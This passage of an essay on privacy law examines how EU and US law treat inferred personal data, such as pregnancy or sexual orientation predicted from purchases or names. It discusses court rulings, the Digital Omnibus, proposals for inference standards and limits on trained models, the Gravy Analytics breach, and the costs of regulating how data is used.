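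Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The head of an environmental organisation refused to file one. The declaration would have named his spouse or partner, and readers can often tell from that name whether a man is gay, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

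Article 9 could have been read more narrowly. It covers data "revealing" a person's political opinions but data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link between the data and the trait. The Court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" information about a person's health. It held that data get the extra protection if someone can discover a person's sexual orientation from them by "comparison or deduction".

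A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a basket of vitamins. In 2024 the Court went further in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. It held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer will take them herself. The ruling therefore also protects the woman who buys pills for her sister. It leaves open whether the invented shop's estimate of a 29% chance of pregnancy, based on purchases of vitamins and plain soap, would count as health data.

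California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that people can demand to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself, and even if it drew them from public records. The opinion rejects the argument that a business doesn't "collect" what it works out for itself, because the act covers information collected about a consumer, not only from her. The business may keep its algorithm secret but must disclose the inference, unless it can prove that the inference is itself a trade secret.

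Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a Californian customer could ask the shop for her 29% score and stop the shop from selling it. She couldn't make the shop delete it, because the right to delete covers only information that a business collects from the consumer. The shop also wouldn't need her permission to calculate the score. If it did so while printing her coupons and kept no record of the score, she would learn nothing by asking for it.

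Washington State passed a stronger law in 2023, the My Health My Data Act. It defines collecting health data to include inferring it from other data, and it requires a business to get the consumer's consent unless it needs the data to provide something she asked for. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns a shopper a "pregnancy prediction score" based on her purchases, so the law clearly covers the Target case, which became public eleven years earlier.

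An opinion article, *Towards a Legal Reconceptualization of Algorithmic 'Inferences' as 'Collection' of Personal Data*, similarly proposes treating inferences as data collection under the GDPR. Companies would then have to limit their inferences to what their purpose requires, as they already must with the data they collect. This would rule out inferences that serve no declared purpose, but a shop whose declared purpose is to find pregnant customers would meet the requirement when it infers who is pregnant.

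The main difficulty with protecting inferred facts is limiting which data the protection covers. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues against relying on categories of sensitive data. Solove concludes that if ordinary data become sensitive whenever they permit a sensitive inference, nearly all personal data are probably sensitive. Names and addresses help predict ethnicity, and liking Britney Spears on Facebook helped predict whether a man was gay. Taken literally, the judgment in C-184/20 could require a shop to get explicit consent before writing down a customer's name and address. Regulators are unlikely to enforce that, so companies would have to guess which cases regulators would pursue. Many companies would protect themselves by asking everyone to consent to everything, which would bring back notice and choice.

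### The Digital Omnibus

Opponents of such broad protection have called the GDPR a "law of everything", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The lawyer Steven Millendorf noted that the draft added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. With these additions, information would not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the people it described, even if another company could.

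This matters for predictions because a firm can build a model without knowing anyone's name. Suppose the shop replaces its customers' names with codes and sends their purchases to a contractor, which trains a pregnancy model. If the contractor has no realistic way to identify the customers, it could do this work outside the GDPR. The shop would still have to comply with the GDPR when it applied the model to a named customer.

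More than 130 civil society groups and unions called the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A leaked earlier draft would also have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone C-184/20. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

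The member states then removed the new definition as well. It was already missing from a leaked compromise text dated February 20, 2026, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the draft also left out the proposed rewording of Article 22 on automated decisions. The governments settled their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, and the final negotiations can't begin until it does.

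The definition of personal data looks safer than it did a year earlier, but the Council's position would also let companies use sensitive data to train AI under new safeguards. The Austrian privacy group noyb says this creates "massive loopholes for AI". For predictive harms, the training provision may matter more than the definition, because training a model to predict an illness requires examples of people known to have it, which sensitive data provide.

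### Standards for inferences

A law could require companies to show that their inferences are good enough to use, instead of classifying data. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they provide. In a 2017 case, for example, the Court of Justice accepted that an exam candidate could use data protection law to check that his script was complete, but not to dispute the marking. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the right to contest an automated decision to fail for the same reason, since a challenge succeeds only if the company has broken a rule, and few rules define a good inference.

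Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences. These either invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify and yet influence important decisions. Before using them widely, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the company's purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

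People could later challenge an inference that failed this test, even if a human had made the final decision. The duty would apply only to use "at scale", so researchers could still experiment.

German credit law provides a precedent. From 2010, anyone who scored borrowers had to use a scientifically sound method and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a prediction on an address alone, and had to tell borrowers if they used their addresses at all. That version of the law is no longer in force, but it shows that legislators can write such standards in a few lines for one well-understood kind of prediction.

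Reliability is the easiest part to measure, but requiring it can encourage a company to collect more data. Suppose a regulator required a shop to be at least 75% sure that a customer is pregnant before treating her as pregnant. The invented shop would fail with its 29%. If it bought the location records that raise the figure to 80%, it would pass, and it would know more about everyone. Preventing that intrusion therefore requires a judgment about what is acceptable, which statistics can't provide.

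Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want companies to decide alone which inferences are acceptable. They also reject the idea that an inference is justified because people have come to expect it, since a practice can become normal without being desirable. But they leave most of the standards to others. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a summary of their article, says that these standards "require further development". A regulator could probably write them for credit, insurance and hiring, but doing so for a chatbot would be much harder because its users can ask for any inference they like.

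### Limits on the trained model

Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier think the risk begins earlier, when someone finishes training a predictive model. Nobody has lost any privacy yet, but whoever holds the model can now estimate a hidden fact about anyone whose proxy data they have or later obtain. They call this ability "prediction power" and compare its origins to carbon emissions, because each person who shares data adds a little to a problem that affects everyone.

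The GDPR places few limits on this stage. A developer can train a model on anonymised records, and the finished model isn't normally personal data, so the developer can store it for years or sell it without consulting anyone.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose applying purpose limitation, the GDPR principle that restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, to models as well. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise depression from recordings of patients' speech, and a recruitment company wants to buy it to screen job applicants. The patients agreed to medical research, and the applicants haven't agreed to anything. But the sale transfers no one's records, so the hospital may not need anyone's permission under a law that covers only personal data. A purpose limit on the model would block the sale without requiring a regulator to foresee which applicants the model would harm.

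Regulators can already act against models in some cases. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The FTC ordered this only after finding a violation, whereas a purpose limit would apply from the start.

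A limit on one model may achieve little if another company can easily build a similar one. The national chain in the earlier example needed data on only 200 women from a baby registry to learn a useful pattern. Purpose limits make more sense for models that depend on rare data, such as recordings of psychiatric patients.

General AI systems are harder to limit in advance. GPT-4 could place a commuter in Melbourne because it knew about hook turns, and it needs the same knowledge to advise a tourist about driving there. No one trained it to find commuters, so a rule limiting it to its original purpose would have nothing to forbid. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) proposes that organisations audit what their models can infer about people from ordinary conversations and publish assessments of the risks. Such audits are feasible, since several research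 teams have run similar tests. But if an audit finds that a model can guess people's home towns, the developer still needs a way to remove that ability without making the model worse at geography.

### Judging by use and risk

Solove would make legal protection proportionate to the harm and risk involved, not to the kind of data, because so much depends on what people do with a prediction. A home address is ordinary information, but a woman could be killed if her violent former husband finds hers. Hospitals need lists of cancer patients to operate, even though those lists are highly sensitive. An opinion piece in The Hill made a similar argument about a proposed American privacy law, urging Congress to focus on the harms and benefits of using data.

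Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of inference without first establishing how many people they had harmed. It bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also bans systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to deduce their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, the last of which Wang and Kosinski's software inferred from dating-site photographs. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. But the biometric ban doesn't cover systems that infer sexual orientation from Facebook likes.

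Outside a short list of banned uses, someone has to judge the risk of each use before it happens, which Crawford and Schultz consider difficult. The company that wants to use the data will often make that judgment itself. A category such as health data is crude, but an employee can apply it without predicting anything.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity evaluates a flow of information by the norms of its setting, with the type of data as one factor among several. A patient who tells her pharmacist about an illness expects him to discuss it with her doctor. If he tells her employer instead, he breaks the norm because the recipient has changed. Telling the employer when the shop closes would break no norm, so the type of data matters as well as the recipient. Nissenbaum and Engelmann argued against "privacy nihilism" on this point.

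Solove and Nissenbaum agree that a regulator has to look at how people use data, but they differ on whether the type of data should count separately. Nissenbaum's contextual integrity has an advantage when harms are hard to foresee, because a regulator can compare a new flow of data with existing norms without predicting who will get hurt. If a shop sells its pregnancy scores to insurers, the regulator can identify the breach of those norms on the day of the sale.

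The theory works less well where norms are new or bad. People have confided in chatbots for only a few years, and there is no settled view of what the companies behind them may infer from those conversations. An old norm may also block a useful flow of information. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, but people can disagree about those purposes too.

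### Gravy Analytics

The Gravy Analytics case of 2024 and 2025 allows a rough comparison between acting early and acting late. Gravy was an American data broker that claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones and other devices. In December 2024 the FTC accused it and its subsidiary Venntel of selling location data without verifying that people had consented. Gravy had also drawn virtual boundaries around places and events, then sold lists of people who had attended a church or an event about a medical condition.

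The proposed settlement barred the companies from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and shelters, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. It also required them to delete their past location data and any products they had made from it, unless they obtained consent or removed the sensitive or identifying details. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman the next month, supported the charges about consent but not the one about inferences. He thought the law the FTC enforces doesn't limit the conclusions a company may draw from data it obtained lawfully.

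On January 4, 2025, ten days before the FTC finalised its settlement order, Gravy's parent company, Unacast, discovered that someone had used a stolen key to enter its cloud storage. A hacker published a sample of more than 30 million location points. The security researcher Baptiste Robert found that the sample included devices at the White House, the Kremlin and military bases, and showed that he could follow individual people to their homes.

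Enforcement after the fact came too late here, although the danger was already known from the FTC's lawsuit against Kochava over very similar data more than two years earlier. A general rule requiring brokers to delete location data after 30 days would have reduced the damage without anyone having to predict a theft. For example, if Gravy had kept a year of signals, the thief would have gotten only about 8% of them under such a rule.

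The Gravy case suggests that rules set in advance protect people only if they are enforced. The published sample also included phones in Europe, where the GDPR had required a legal basis for collecting such data since 2018. Gravy's customers could also use the lists of churchgoers even if nobody stole the data, and if Gravy deleted its own data, the copies it had already sold would remain.

### What broad limits would cost

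Defenders of open use can reply to Crawford and Schultz that the benefits of data cannot be listed in advance any more than the harms can. On this view, a rule that limits data to the purposes foreseen at collection will block discoveries that nobody foresaw.

The best examples come from medicine. In the early 2000s, researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration studied the painkiller Vioxx using the records of 1.4 million Kaiser Permanente patients, which doctors had kept for treatment. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the drug in 2004 after a separate trial, but records like these can show how much damage a drug did and may reveal the next dangerous one sooner. Asking each patient for consent could have distorted the estimate by excluding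 those who had died of heart attacks.

People harmed by an excessive restriction are also hard to identify. A patient who dies because nobody was allowed to link two databases doesn't know what was missed, just as a woman who is never shown a job advert doesn't, so neither will complain to a regulator.

Privacy law can also reduce the supply of ordinary products. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and cut launches of new apps by half. They didn't estimate the value of the privacy that people gained, so their findings don't show that the law was a mistake. The findings also cover the whole regulation, so they don't show what effect a narrower rule on inferences would have.

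Exceptions can make these limits less of an obstacle to science. The GDPR allows research on sensitive data without consent if a law provides for it and the researchers take precautions. The scope of this exception depends on what counts as research. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have given the GDPR its first definition of scientific research, one that included work with a commercial aim. Wyber points out that other EU laws might then adopt it. Too narrow a definition could exclude a drug company looking for side effects, while too wide a definition could let a retailer describe its pregnancy model as research.

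Defenders of open use have a good reason to prefer limits on what people do with predictions. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act lets scientists study genes but stops health insurers from acting on the results. A ban on collecting genetic data would have prevented the research as well as the insurers' use of it. The risk is that data can remain after the limits on its use end. An assurance that ICE would not use Medicaid patients' records for enforcement lasted more than a decade, but when it ended, the records still contained the patients' addresses, and ICE obtained them.

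How strict a limit should be depends on how much harm it prevents and how well regulators can recognise dangerous uses. Suppose companies propose 100 new uses of data, of which 95 are harmless and worth $1 million each to the public, and five are harmful. The table compares the net result of three policies, using invented figures. The screening policy blocks 60% of the harmful uses and 10% of the harmless ones.

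| Policy | Each harmful use costs $10 million | Each harmful use costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | +$45 million | −$55 million |
| Ban everything | $0 | $0 |
| Screen each use beforehand | +$65.5 million | +$25.5 million |

Screening gives the best result in both columns even though it misses two of the five harmful uses. This advantage depends on regulators spotting danger better than chance. If they stopped 10% of both the harmful and the harmless uses, screening would shrink the $45 million gain to $40.5 million and the $55 million loss to $49.5 million. The table also assumes that money can make up for every harm. That may be nearly true of an expensive loan, but it is much less true of a disclosed pregnancy. This is a reason to accept more mistaken refusals when a company wants to predict something whose disclosure can't be undone.
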